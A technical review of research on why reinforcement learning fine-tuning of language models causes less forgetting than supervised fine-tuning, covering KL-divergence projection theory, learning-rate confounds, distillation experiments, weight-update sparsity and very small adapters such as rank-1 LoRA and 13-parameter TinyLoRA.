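A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(logit). Treat the three answers as three options with independently adjustable logits. The average policy gradient then changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

π(y) · (R(y) − average reward)

The average reward at the start is 0.4. Before multiplying by the learning rate, A's logit rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, B's rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the wrong answer's logit falls by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A and B would keep their original three-to-one ratio only if their logits rose equally. A gains more because the model samples it more often, and as A becomes more common, its lead grows faster.

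It is possible to follow the example to the end by taking very small steps along the exact average gradient. B rises from 10% to about 12%, then declines as A takes over. These are the results when 99% of answers are correct, with SFT on B for comparison:

| Policy with 99% correct answers | A | B | KL(π‖π₀), bits | KL(π₀‖π), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratio of A to B | 74.3% | 24.8% | 1.24 | 3.02 |
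| Policy gradient | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.47 | 3.18 |
| SFT on B alone | 0.9% | 98.1% | 3.13 | 4.73 |

Policy gradient doesn't converge to the nearest policy, but it stays much closer to the base model than SFT on B does. With unlimited training it would approach a policy that always answers A, which is 1.74 bits from the base model, compared with 1.32 for the nearest policy. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the errors in fitting each round to have a finite sum, and these errors shrink too slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps.

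Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same effect for GRPO. With softmax logits, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities. They confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct answers and no KL penalty. The correct answer that was most likely at the start ended up with nearly all the probability. When the correct answers started out equally likely, one still took over, because random differences between batches gave it a lead that later updates amplified. A correct answer that becomes too rare to appear in a batch gets no reinforcement and is unlikely to recover.

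*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting of this kind, REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty eventually put all the probability on one answer. Adding a penalty doesn't necessarily remove the bias. According to *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), RL with a penalty is also more likely to reinforce the correct answers that the base model already favoured.

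A different update rule does preserve the proportions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse mirror descent, which at every round maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the most recent policy. If it solves each round exactly, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(tηR(y))

where η controls the size of each round's move. Every correct answer's logit rises by the same amount, so A and B stay at three to one and the policy approaches the projection. This is the same formula as the optimum of the objective with a KL penalty, with β equal to 1/(tη), so mirror descent acts like a penalty on distance from the base model that gradually weakens.

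Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but REINFORCE drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward rises at every step. Recovery then takes an exponentially large number of steps. This happens even with exact gradients, and with or without a KL penalty that ties the policy to the base model. It requires graded rewards, because with a reward of 0 or 1 the average reward is the pass rate, which can't rise while correct answers become rarer. So sampling from the current model doesn't by itself guarantee that training will preserve what the base model did well.

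These results treat each answer as having its own logit, or use other simple models. In a language model, answers share billions of weights, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Any long answer also has many correct wordings, so a policy that collapsed onto one of them would be far from the base model, even if that wording was the most likely one at the start. Training runs stop well before this point. How close they stay to the base model therefore depends partly on when they stop, which the theorem about the final policy doesn't cover.

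### Which direction of KL divergence?

The theorem concerns KL(π‖π₀), but in the ParityMNIST experiments KL(π₀‖π) was the best predictor of forgetting, by a narrow margin. KL(π₀‖π) is infinite for any perfect policy, because such a policy gives zero probability to wrong answers that the base model sometimes gives. It is therefore the same for the projection as for a policy that always answers B.

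The mismatch is less serious for policies that still make some mistakes. At any fixed success rate below 100%, the divergence in each direction is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the old and new success rates. The second reaches its minimum, zero, when the correct answers keep their original proportions relative to one another and the wrong answers do too. The same policy is therefore nearest in both directions, and the three policies rank in the same order in both columns of the table above.

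The two directions of KL divergence still behave differently as the last errors disappear. With the original ratio of A to B, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases KL(π‖π₀) from 1.24 to 1.31 bits, but KL(π₀‖π) from 3.02 to 5.01 bits. If forgetting followed KL(π₀‖π), a very accurate model would forget a lot whichever method trained it, and it isn't obvious why removing the last few wrong answers should cause so much extra forgetting.

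The theory also doesn't explain why a model that moves further from its starting point forgets more. The projection describes behaviour on the new task's prompts, whereas forgetting happens on other prompts, through the weights they share. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic explanation for this. In the small image network, they found that individual updates with a larger change in KL divergence on digits tended to point more in the direction that worsened performance on clothing, but this is only a correlation.

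### Separating the possible causes

To separate the effect of sampling from the current model from that of penalising wrong answers, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the chemistry questions with GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce, SFT and SimPO. Only GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce sample from the current model, and only GRPO and SimPO penalise wrong answers. The two methods that sample from the current model behaved much alike, as did the two that don't. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with less forgetting and a smaller KL divergence from the base model.

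This is good evidence against the idea that RL forgets less because it learns from its failures. The comparison between SimPO and SFT isn't perfectly controlled, because their losses also differ in form. The researchers chose SimPO because simply raising the probability of good outputs and lowering that of bad ones made training unstable. The comparison between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a model can keep its old abilities without any penalty on wrong answers.

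Removing the KL penalty also changed little in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. When Lai and colleagues removed it in their sequence of seven image-and-text tasks, GRPO finished with an average accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 60.0% with the penalty. But without the penalty, training became unstable late in the sequence, and the researchers had to restart some runs from earlier checkpoints until one succeeded. The 59.5% figure therefore comes from the runs that worked.

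Removing the penalty hurt general abilities more. On a test of whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in an image, the base model scored 86.6% when it reasoned before answering. GRPO raised that score to 88.5% with the penalty but lowered it to 74.2% without it. When the model answered directly, GRPO without the penalty raised the score from 82.2% to 87.6%. So the penalty isn't necessary for remembering the trained tasks, but it can protect a model's reasoning.

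Chen and colleagues also replaced GRPO with a form of REINFORCE that uses the raw reward with no advantage estimate. It forgot little, but it generally learned less than GRPO, which makes the low forgetting less impressive. On Countdown, for example, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 7.5 points, compared with GRPO's 60.4. The Qwen 2.5 7B results on the same task allow a fairer comparison with SFT because the gains were similar, at 11.9 points for REINFORCE and 10.4 for SFT. Performance on other tasks fell by 29.2 points with SFT and didn't fall at all with REINFORCE.

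The advantage estimate may still help somewhat. With Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval, REINFORCE and GRPO made almost the same gain (17.8 and 18.4 points), but REINFORCE lost 7.7 points on other tasks and GRPO lost 3.4. SFT lost 27.8 points in that experiment, so most of the gap between SFT and GRPO remained without an advantage estimate.

### Supervised training on nearby answers

If a model forgets less because it trains on its own outputs, SFT should also cause less forgetting when its targets are close to what the model would write. Chen and colleagues tested this with a method they call Iterative-SFT. At the start of each pass through the data, the current model answers the prompts, and the researchers then train it on only the correct answers with ordinary SFT. This closely resembles the alternation in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

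They trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on IFEval and MMLU until the accuracy matched that of SFT on a stronger model's answers. Iterative-SFT reached that level with little or no forgetting. Its samples are slightly out of date for most of each pass, so the method doesn't seem to need fully up-to-date samples. Self-SFT, which samples from the base model only once, still forgets a great deal. This is a problem for the projection account, because Self-SFT's targets come from the projection itself.

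In the ParityMNIST experiment, SFT on the nearest correct labels forgot less than RL, even though the learner did no sampling. Shenfeld and colleagues' formula for those labels minimises KL(π₀‖q) over label distributions q that are always correct. Strictly, this is infinite for every q, because the base network gives some probability to wrong labels. But the infinite part is the same for every q, and ignoring it gives the projection again, which deletes the wrong labels and rescales the rest. SFT on these targets could beat RL because, unlike policy gradient, it doesn't tend to favour whichever correct label is already most likely.

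SFT can also reproduce RL's result by training on the outputs of a model that RL has already trained. In the same image setting, a network trained this way matched the RL-trained network on both the new and the old task, within the noise. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with language models, using SFT on answers that a model had produced throughout a GRPO run. SFT gained slightly less than GRPO on the new task and forgot slightly more.

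Together these experiments suggest that on-policy sampling helps mainly by supplying targets close to the model's existing behaviour. A developer who could find such targets another way might get the same benefit. For a real language model, nobody can list every correct answer to a prompt and calculate its probability, so sampling is the practical way to find these targets.

### A rival explanation based on the advantage

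Lai and colleagues instead argue that RL causes less forgetting because of how it weights its updates. They define the forgetting risk of an update g as gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information matrix for the old tasks. F measures how sensitive the model's outputs on those tasks are to parameter changes in each direction, so an update is high-risk if it is large in sensitive directions.

For a single prompt, they derive the relation

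average risk of an RL update = Var(R) × risk of an SFT update + an error term

The reward variance, Var(R), is at most 1/4 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. That gives 0.24 in the three-answer example and about 0.01 at a pass rate of 1%. RL would therefore make small updates on questions the model nearly always fails, while SFT would make updates as large as on any other question.

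The derivation assumes that the error term is small, which requires the model's own answers to disrupt old tasks as much, on average, as the target answer that SFT uses. The competing explanations differ on whether outside targets are more disruptive than the model's own answers. By assuming that they are not, the derivation rules out an effect of on-policy data from the start.

The protective factor Var(R) also disappears in the version of GRPO that Lai and colleagues describe. The factor comes from the average squared advantage when the advantage is the reward minus its mean, but this version also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage equal to 1. Even where the result applies, it concerns the risk of one update. If RL makes smaller updates but needs more of them to learn the task, the total damage could be the same.

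Experiments with other weightings also count against this explanation. 1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so its average squared weight equals the pass rate. At a pass rate of 90%, that is 0.9, ten times the reward variance of 0.09, yet 1–0 Reinforce retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. Chen and colleagues' results with raw-reward REINFORCE also count against it.

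Lai and colleagues also tested a method based on their account. They expected that questions the model always fails would add noise to training, so they removed those questions before running GRPO. This left about half the data, and forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points instead of falling, though it was still less than SFT's 10.4. The smaller dataset may have had other effects, so the test isn't decisive.

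### Why a method that seeks one peak can preserve another

According to a well-known argument, RL ought to forget more than SFT. As the number of samples grows, SFT minimises KL(target‖π), which becomes very large if the model π gives little probability to something the target does often. This pushes the model to cover all of the target's modes. RL with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖target), where the target is the optimal policy for the penalised objective. That divergence can be small even if the model covers only one mode, so one might expect RL to abandon old behaviour in favour of new.

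Chen and colleagues examined this argument with a simulation that used probability distributions over a single number in place of language models. The target distribution has a large peak centred on −3, representing old knowledge, and a smaller one centred on 3.5, representing the new task. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the model's distribution overlapped with each peak, on a scale from 0 to 1. The SFT version trained on samples from the new peak, and the RL version on samples from the model itself.

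The traditional argument held when the model was a single bell curve that began over the old peak. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL. A single bell curve can't cover both peaks well, so it has to stretch or move. SFT stretched it more than RL did, which left more of it over the old peak.

The result reversed when the model had two bell curves. One began near the old peak, at −3.5, and the other at 0.5, short of the new peak. SFT stretched the second curve towards the new samples and took probability from the first, which reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. RL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first almost unchanged. A model with a separate component for the new behaviour can adjust that component without disturbing the rest. Chen and colleagues argue that language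 models are more like this than like a single curve, because they have many different behaviours.

The learning rate also mattered in this simulation. At 0.15, SFT reached the new peak but damaged the old one. At 0.01, RL succeeded but SFT failed to reach the new peak. RL also had an advantage that pass-or-fail rewards don't provide, because minimising KL(π‖target) scores each sample by the target's probability density at that point. Even a sample far from the new peak therefore indicates which way to move, whereas a model trained with a reward of 0 or 1 would get no such guidance if it never produced a success.

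RL's protection weakened as the new task became less familiar. When Chen and colleagues increased the gap between the second curve's starting point and the new peak from 3 units to between 4 and 6, the RL version began to lose its overlap with the old peak too.

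## Is the on-policy data responsible, or the learning rate?

The learning rate scales every update to a model's weights. Some earlier comparisons used a rate ten or fifty times higher for SFT than for RL, so SFT may have caused more forgetting because it took larger steps, regardless of whether the model wrote the training outputs. Recent experiments support much of this explanation, but they don't fully settle the question for RL with a sparse reward.

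### A controlled comparison

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) isolated the effect of on-policy data with distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's token probabilities. A teacher can assign probabilities to any text, so the researchers could change the source of the training outputs and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

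Their main student was Llama-3.2-1B. The teachers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each of which they had first trained on one of three tasks: medical questions, science questions and Countdown puzzles with three numbers. They varied three things independently:

- whether the student or the teacher wrote the outputs
- whether the loss at each token was KL(teacher‖student) or KL(student‖teacher)
- whether the learning rate was 0.00001 or 0.00005

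Training on teacher-written outputs with KL(teacher‖student) amounts to SFT on fresh samples from the teacher. Training on student-written outputs with KL(student‖teacher) is the usual form of on-policy distillation. The researchers trained each combination for 150 updates with three random seeds and measured forgetting on seven unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, programming, social reasoning and safety.

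| | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score on unrelated benchmarks | at most 1.3 points | −11.2 to −14.0 points |
| Share of weights that changed by less than 0.000001 | 85.3–89.6% | 51.9–60.0% |

The ranges cover both writers and both losses. With KL(teacher‖student), accuracy on the trained tasks averaged 71% to 73%, whichever model wrote the outputs and at either learning rate. The higher rate therefore brought no real gain on those tasks, and it lowered scores elsewhere by more than 11 points. With KL(student‖teacher), accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%. This loss produces almost no gradient for a token to which the student gives very low probability, even if the teacher gives it a high one, so it works better on text that the student wrote.

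In a finer sweep on Countdown, with learning rates up to 0.00006, forgetting again rose with the learning rate, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training outputs. At a given rate, students trained on the teacher's outputs usually forgot slightly less, the opposite of what the on-policy explanation predicts. The pattern also held when the researchers distilled Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-1.5B, and when they used mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, though they ran each mathematics condition only once.

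The optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) may explain why the learning rate matters so much. Piskorz and colleagues used a version of Adam, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This division largely cancels differences in overall scale, so a method whose gradients are uniformly smaller doesn't necessarily take smaller steps.

The results on weight changes also cast doubt on an earlier claim by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) that RL leaves most weights almost untouched, whereas SFT changes many more. Piskorz and colleagues looked up the learning rates used to train the models in that comparison. The median for SFT was 0.000005, ten times the median of 0.0000005 for the RL and preference-trained models. Several of the preference-trained models had learned from fixed datasets, so on-policy sampling can't explain their sparse updates.

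### What on-policy data did improve

On-policy data did help students generalise to harder puzzles. The Countdown students attempted four-number puzzles without further training. At the lower learning rate, students trained on outputs closer to their own scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained on outputs closer to the teacher's. This held for both losses and both model families.

The advantage didn't reliably last through further training. After 300 steps of RL on four-number puzzles, the best results came from students that had learned from the teacher's outputs, even though those students had started near zero.

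On-policy data could also stop a student from copying its teacher's style. In a separate experiment, the teacher was told to reason in Spanish. Students that trained on their own outputs with KL(student‖teacher) mostly kept using English, while students in every other condition switched to Spanish almost completely. A likely reason is that the teacher still predicts more English after a student's English text, so the student can match it without changing language. Each condition had only one run, but the result fits the idea that learning from a model's own outputs avoids unnecessary changes. The benchmarks for forgetting could easily miss such a change.

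### What distillation leaves open about reward

The projection account depends on many policies tying for the highest reward, whereas a teacher gives the student one distribution to match. Training moves the student towards that distribution whether the student or the teacher writes the outputs, and the distribution may be near the base model or far from it.

The experiment therefore shows that on-policy sampling doesn't protect a model much when the destination is fixed. It doesn't test whether sampling helps by leading the model to a nearer one. Piskorz and colleagues measured accuracy, forgetting and weight changes, but not divergence from the base model. If the students trained at the higher learning rate diverged further on the new task, as they may have, the proposed link between KL(π₀‖π) and forgetting could still hold.

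The feedback was also much richer than in RL, since the student received a full set of target probabilities at every token. GRPO's gradient is noisier, and it could respond differently to a higher learning rate. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger models either.

### Can SFT learn as much at a lower rate?

If a lower learning rate reduces forgetting only because the model learns less of the new task, RL still has an advantage. Chen and colleagues reported this problem for Self-SFT, which trains a model on its own correct answers. They compared learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, with two or ten passes through the data. The model forgot less at the lower rate, but it didn't become as accurate on the new task as it did at the higher rate, even with more passes.

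Testing only two learning rates a factor of ten apart can easily miss a good setting between them. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) searched more widely and varied the batch size, the number of examples in each update. A smaller batch allows more updates in the same number of passes over the data, so a model can make the necessary change in smaller steps.

They tried to reproduce the worst case of SFT forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. They had to infer some of the original settings but found a similar pattern of severe forgetting under SFT and little under GRPO. They then found another SFT setting that matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU with essentially no loss on other tasks, and that improved MMLU accuracy more than the SFT run with severe forgetting. This counters the claim that SFT can teach a model as much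 as RL only by causing forgetting.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on the old ones. A developer who looked only at the new task would have chosen the more damaging setting. The tool-use test had only 97 questions, and the researchers used the same questions to choose settings and to report results, so a one-point difference on it means little.

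*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains a similar example. Cutting the SFT learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.000005 lowered a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 22.1% to 21.3%, but raised its instruction-following score from 54.4% to 68.9%, close to the base model's 73.9%.

Such large reductions are possible because forgetting can set in abruptly. In *Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning*, Catalan-Tatjer and Geiping describe some settings where a model loses old abilities gradually as it learns. In others, a small change to the training recipe turns learning without forgetting into severe forgetting, with no further gain on the new task.

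Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer a mechanism for the learning rate's effect. They trained four models of 1 billion parameters with SFT and compared them at the same training loss. Models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal activations had rotated further from the base model's. For a given update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but each further increase in step size improved the loss by less.

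Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 1 unit and rotates the activations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.6 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 8 units then takes either eight short steps, which rotate the activations by 8 degrees in total, or five long steps, which rotate them by 10. Rofin and colleagues measured the loss on the training examples, so their result doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on new ones.

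The optimiser matters too. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that a model forgets less during SFT when the optimiser is the same one used in its original training, and that it does as well or better on the new task.

A lower learning rate doesn't always reduce forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that one pass of SFT on reasoning problems at a rate of 0.00005 lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%. At 0.00001, the score fell to 40.5%, and the model also learned less mathematics. A second pass at the lower rate raised the mathematics score but barely changed the instruction-following score. The model may have been stuck partway through learning a new style of answer, in which case too little training could do more damage than a longer run or a higher rate.

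### Why does training on its own answers make a model forget?

Self-SFT is harder to reconcile with the on-policy explanation, because it caused severe forgetting even though its training answers come from the projection, the nearest policy that is always right.

The trained model often ended up far from that projection. Suppose training changed only how often a model was right, and left the relative probabilities among its correct answers and among its wrong answers unchanged. If the model still failed one time in a million, KL(π₀‖π) could be at most 20 bits, or 14 nats. Chen and colleagues measured 39.3 for Llama 3.2 1B after Self-SFT on MMLU. If that is a total over whole answers, Self-SFT must have changed much more than the model's success rate. But Qwen 2.5 1.5B also forgot a good deal after a much smaller divergence on the same task, so missing the projection can't fully explain the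 forgetting.

The limited data could be partly responsible. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and kept the correct ones. These are a tiny fraction of the possible correct answers, so a model that learns their exact wording moves far from the base model, even though it wrote them itself. Repeated passes over the same answers would strengthen this effect. The researchers didn't vary the number of samples, and they tested repetition only by comparing two passes with ten, so neither explanation has been tested cleanly.

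The learning-rate explanation has more direct support, because lowering the rate reduced forgetting. The default rate for the two small models was 0.0001, twice the rate at which Piskorz and colleagues' students lost more than 11 points. One of the two was the same Llama 3.2 1B. But absolute rates are hard to compare across model sizes. Chen and colleagues list a rate of only 0.000005 for their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and SFT on a stronger model's answers still caused severe forgetting in those models.

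Training a model on its own answers can harm it even when the answers aren't filtered for correctness. Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and used all of them for SFT on the same model. The average gradient is zero at the start, because the model already matches the distribution that produced the data, yet instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate.

The company suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the full distribution, so the model moves a little at every update. The fixed training data then becomes off-policy, and the errors build up. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because 1–0 Reinforce also trained on finite batches and forgot little, although it drew new answers as the model changed.

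Iterative-SFT, which collects new answers before each pass, also caused little forgetting. These answers are both more up to date and more varied than reused ones, so we can't tell from this result which property helps. A better test would draw new answers from the unchanged base model at every update. If that prevented forgetting, the problem with Self-SFT would be its limited data. If forgetting remained at a matched learning rate, the more likely cause would be that the answers came from an outdated model.

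### When RL forgets

Luo and colleagues found that on-policy sampling doesn't always prevent forgetting when a model learns a sequence of unfamiliar tasks. Adding GRPO's usual KL penalty, which covers only the current task's prompts, didn't prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

A narrow reward can also damage abilities that it doesn't measure. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that RL on reasoning tasks alone reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance on perception by 7%. An older example is Video PreTraining, a 2022 project that taught a model to play Minecraft from recorded play and then improved it with RL. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that without the penalty for moving away from the original model, training made some progress and then collapsed, which the project's researchers blamed on forgetting.

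In robot models, on-policy RL can be necessary for retention without being sufficient. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when such models learned a series of tasks through RL. Replacing RL with SFT caused severe forgetting, but so did keeping RL and removing any one of the other required features of the training.

### How much of the effect belongs to on-policy sampling?

Differences in learning rate don't easily explain some of the evidence for on-policy sampling. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT learning rates as low as 0.00001, which was safe in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, and SFT still did worse than RL. They also found that a small image network trained with SFT forgot less when the labels were closer to the base model's own answers, so the choice of targets can matter even when the loss stays the same.

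Much of the gap that earlier studies reported between SFT and RL seems to come from how they tuned SFT. In language models, the remaining benefit of on-policy sampling may be mainly that it needs less careful tuning. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which the model writes text without seeing a worked example, and a copy that does see the example supplies target probabilities for that text. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, SFT was highly competitive. The on-policy method tolerated a wider range of settings, but it could also cause a great deal of forgetting for a small extra gain.

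That comparison used dense feedback, as Piskorz and colleagues' did. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with sparse-reward RL only in the MMLU experiment and others like it, where they tuned SFT for retention but took GRPO's settings from earlier work. How much on-policy sampling contributes in ordinary RL therefore remains uncertain, but it probably accounts for much less than the full gap in the original comparisons.

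## How small a change to the weights does reinforcement learning need?

The comparison so far has mostly been about a model's behavior. This section covers how the weights move during RL when the developer leaves all of them free to change, and how few numbers RL needs to adjust for the model to learn the task. The two answers can differ, because training may slightly change billions of weights even when a far simpler change would have worked as well.

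### Do most weights stay the same?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Across seven training methods, RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86.0% were unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

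The changed weights lay in nearly every matrix of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted the independent directions in each matrix's update (its rank) and found averages above 99% of the maximum. An update can be sparse without having low rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix leaves 99.98% of its weights the same, but the change has the full rank of 4,096. A rank-1 adapter, by contrast, can change every weight, but only in a single direction.

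To see whether the unchanged weights mattered, the researchers ran PRIME, an on-policy method that also rewards intermediate steps. They then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed. This restricted model solved 72.2% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 69.8% after full training. The method doesn't easily save computation, because finding those weights took a complete training run.

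Much of this sparsity comes from the way computers store the weights. Most models use bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, and values between them are rounded to the nearer one. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a standard RL learning rate of 0.000001, and the optimiser typically moves a weight by no more than about that amount per update. A weight near 0.02 would therefore need about 60 updates in the same direction to cross half the gap and change its stored value.

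Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, which keeps about seven significant digits. The models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. Many of the weights that looked unchanged had probably moved by less than bfloat16 can record.

A fixed threshold also misjudges very small weights, because it counts a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged. Using a test that adapts to the size of each weight, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The gap between the methods is real, but it supports the claim that RL made smaller changes more strongly than the claim that RL left most of the model unchanged.

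Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on outputs close to the model's own. In their experiments, SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from GRPO made almost no difference. The lower learning rates of the published RL models could instead explain the sparsity.

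The rank measurements have a similar weakness, because the rank of a matrix counts every direction, however weak. Adding a little random noise to a rank-1 update usually gives it full rank. Shenfeld and colleagues also found full-rank updates under every training method they tried, but nearly all of a full-rank update's effect may still come from a few directions.

### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues argue that RL also changes different parts of a matrix than SFT does. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction. The strength of each piece is called its singular value, and the strongest pieces define the matrix's principal directions. RL barely changed the singular values or the principal directions. SFT changed both much more, even in a pair of Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematics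 scores.

They explain this by saying that on-policy training takes small steps, the structure of the pretrained matrices steers those steps away from the principal directions, and bfloat16 then hides the smallest changes. The proofs don't fully support this explanation. They show that a small update can't rotate the principal directions far when there is a clear gap between the singular values, but this is true whatever the direction of the update. Small rotations alone therefore don't show that RL avoids the principal directions.

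More direct evidence comes from individual weights. The researchers identified "principal weights", the entries that are largest when only the strongest pieces of a matrix are kept, and found that RL changed them less often than chance would predict. Rounding could also explain this result. Storable values are farther apart for large weights, so a small change is more likely to be rounded away. When the researchers excluded principal weights that were themselves small, the overlap with RL's changes fell further, as expected if rounding were the cause.

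The same problem affects a test on Qwen3-4B-Base. Zhu and colleagues scrambled the weights of two layers in a way that left the model's outputs the same. In those layers, the overlap between the weights RL then changed and those it changed in an ordinary run fell to chance. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained matrices determines where RL makes changes. But scrambling also alters which weights are small enough for a tiny change to register.

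Their training experiments are stronger evidence. When they used RL to train only the half of the weights with the highest principal scores, the model moved away from its starting policy slowly and learned less. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training.

They also compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, an adapter that starts out aligned with the principal directions. PiSSA gave no clear benefit, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early. This may be partly because both of PiSSA's matrices start at non-zero values, so the same learning rate can move the model further than with LoRA, where one of the two matrices starts at zero and limits the first steps.

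Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained as web-research and coding agents. They also found it in two models trained on fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, so it isn't unique to on-policy RL. The pattern describes only what happens when training can change every weight, so it provides little evidence about how many adjustable numbers training needs.

### Rank-1 adapters

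Thinking Machines tested this by training adapters of different ranks with a simple policy gradient method that rewarded correct answers. The main experiments trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems. The company avoided Qwen models here because their pretraining data included material that improves math performance, which makes it harder to tell what RL has added.

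The learning rate was tuned separately for each setting. A comparison at one shared rate would have been unfair, because adapters worked best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. With well-chosen rates, even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. They also performed well over a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning did.

The result held on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset of 103,000 problems. Qwen3-8B-Base had almost identical learning curves with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning. The trained models also performed similarly on AIME competition problems that weren't in the training set. With both methods, answers grew longer and the models began to backtrack and check earlier steps.

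SFT can work well with small adapters too, as long as the dataset is small enough. Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning throughout. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. The company attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity, which it expected to happen much later in RL because each episode conveys so little information about the reward.

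The adapter's placement mattered more than its rank. Each block of a language model contains attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and larger feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. In SFT, adapters with 250 million parameters on the attention matrices did worse than adapters with 240 million on the feed-forward matrices. Attention-only adapters also did worse in RL on MATH.

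### Thirteen parameters

A rank-1 adapter still has millions of parameters. Morris and colleagues went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA, which adjusts each matrix using directions it already contains:

1. Apply singular value decomposition to each frozen matrix W and keep only its two strongest pieces. This gives two output directions (U), two strengths (Σ) and two input directions (V).
2. Add a correction UΣRVᵀ to W, where R is a 2 × 2 matrix that controls how the two pieces are mixed and scaled. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of R directly.
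3. Instead of training R, build it as v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …, where each P is a fixed random matrix and only the numbers v are trainable.
4. Share the same values of v among several matrices.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 blocks with seven such matrices in each, so one number per matrix gives 196 parameters. Sharing each number among up to 16 matrices reduces the total to 13. A 13-parameter adapter can therefore change billions of weights. Each parameter changes many matrices at once, in directions that the original weights and the random matrices fix in advance.

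The corrections lie entirely within the two strongest directions of each matrix. Zhu and colleagues found that unrestricted RL changes the weights little in those directions, but RL can evidently still learn when restricted to them.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for three passes over GSM8K's 7,500 problems, sampling four answers per problem in each pass and using no KL penalty. They tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and used the best. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 points.

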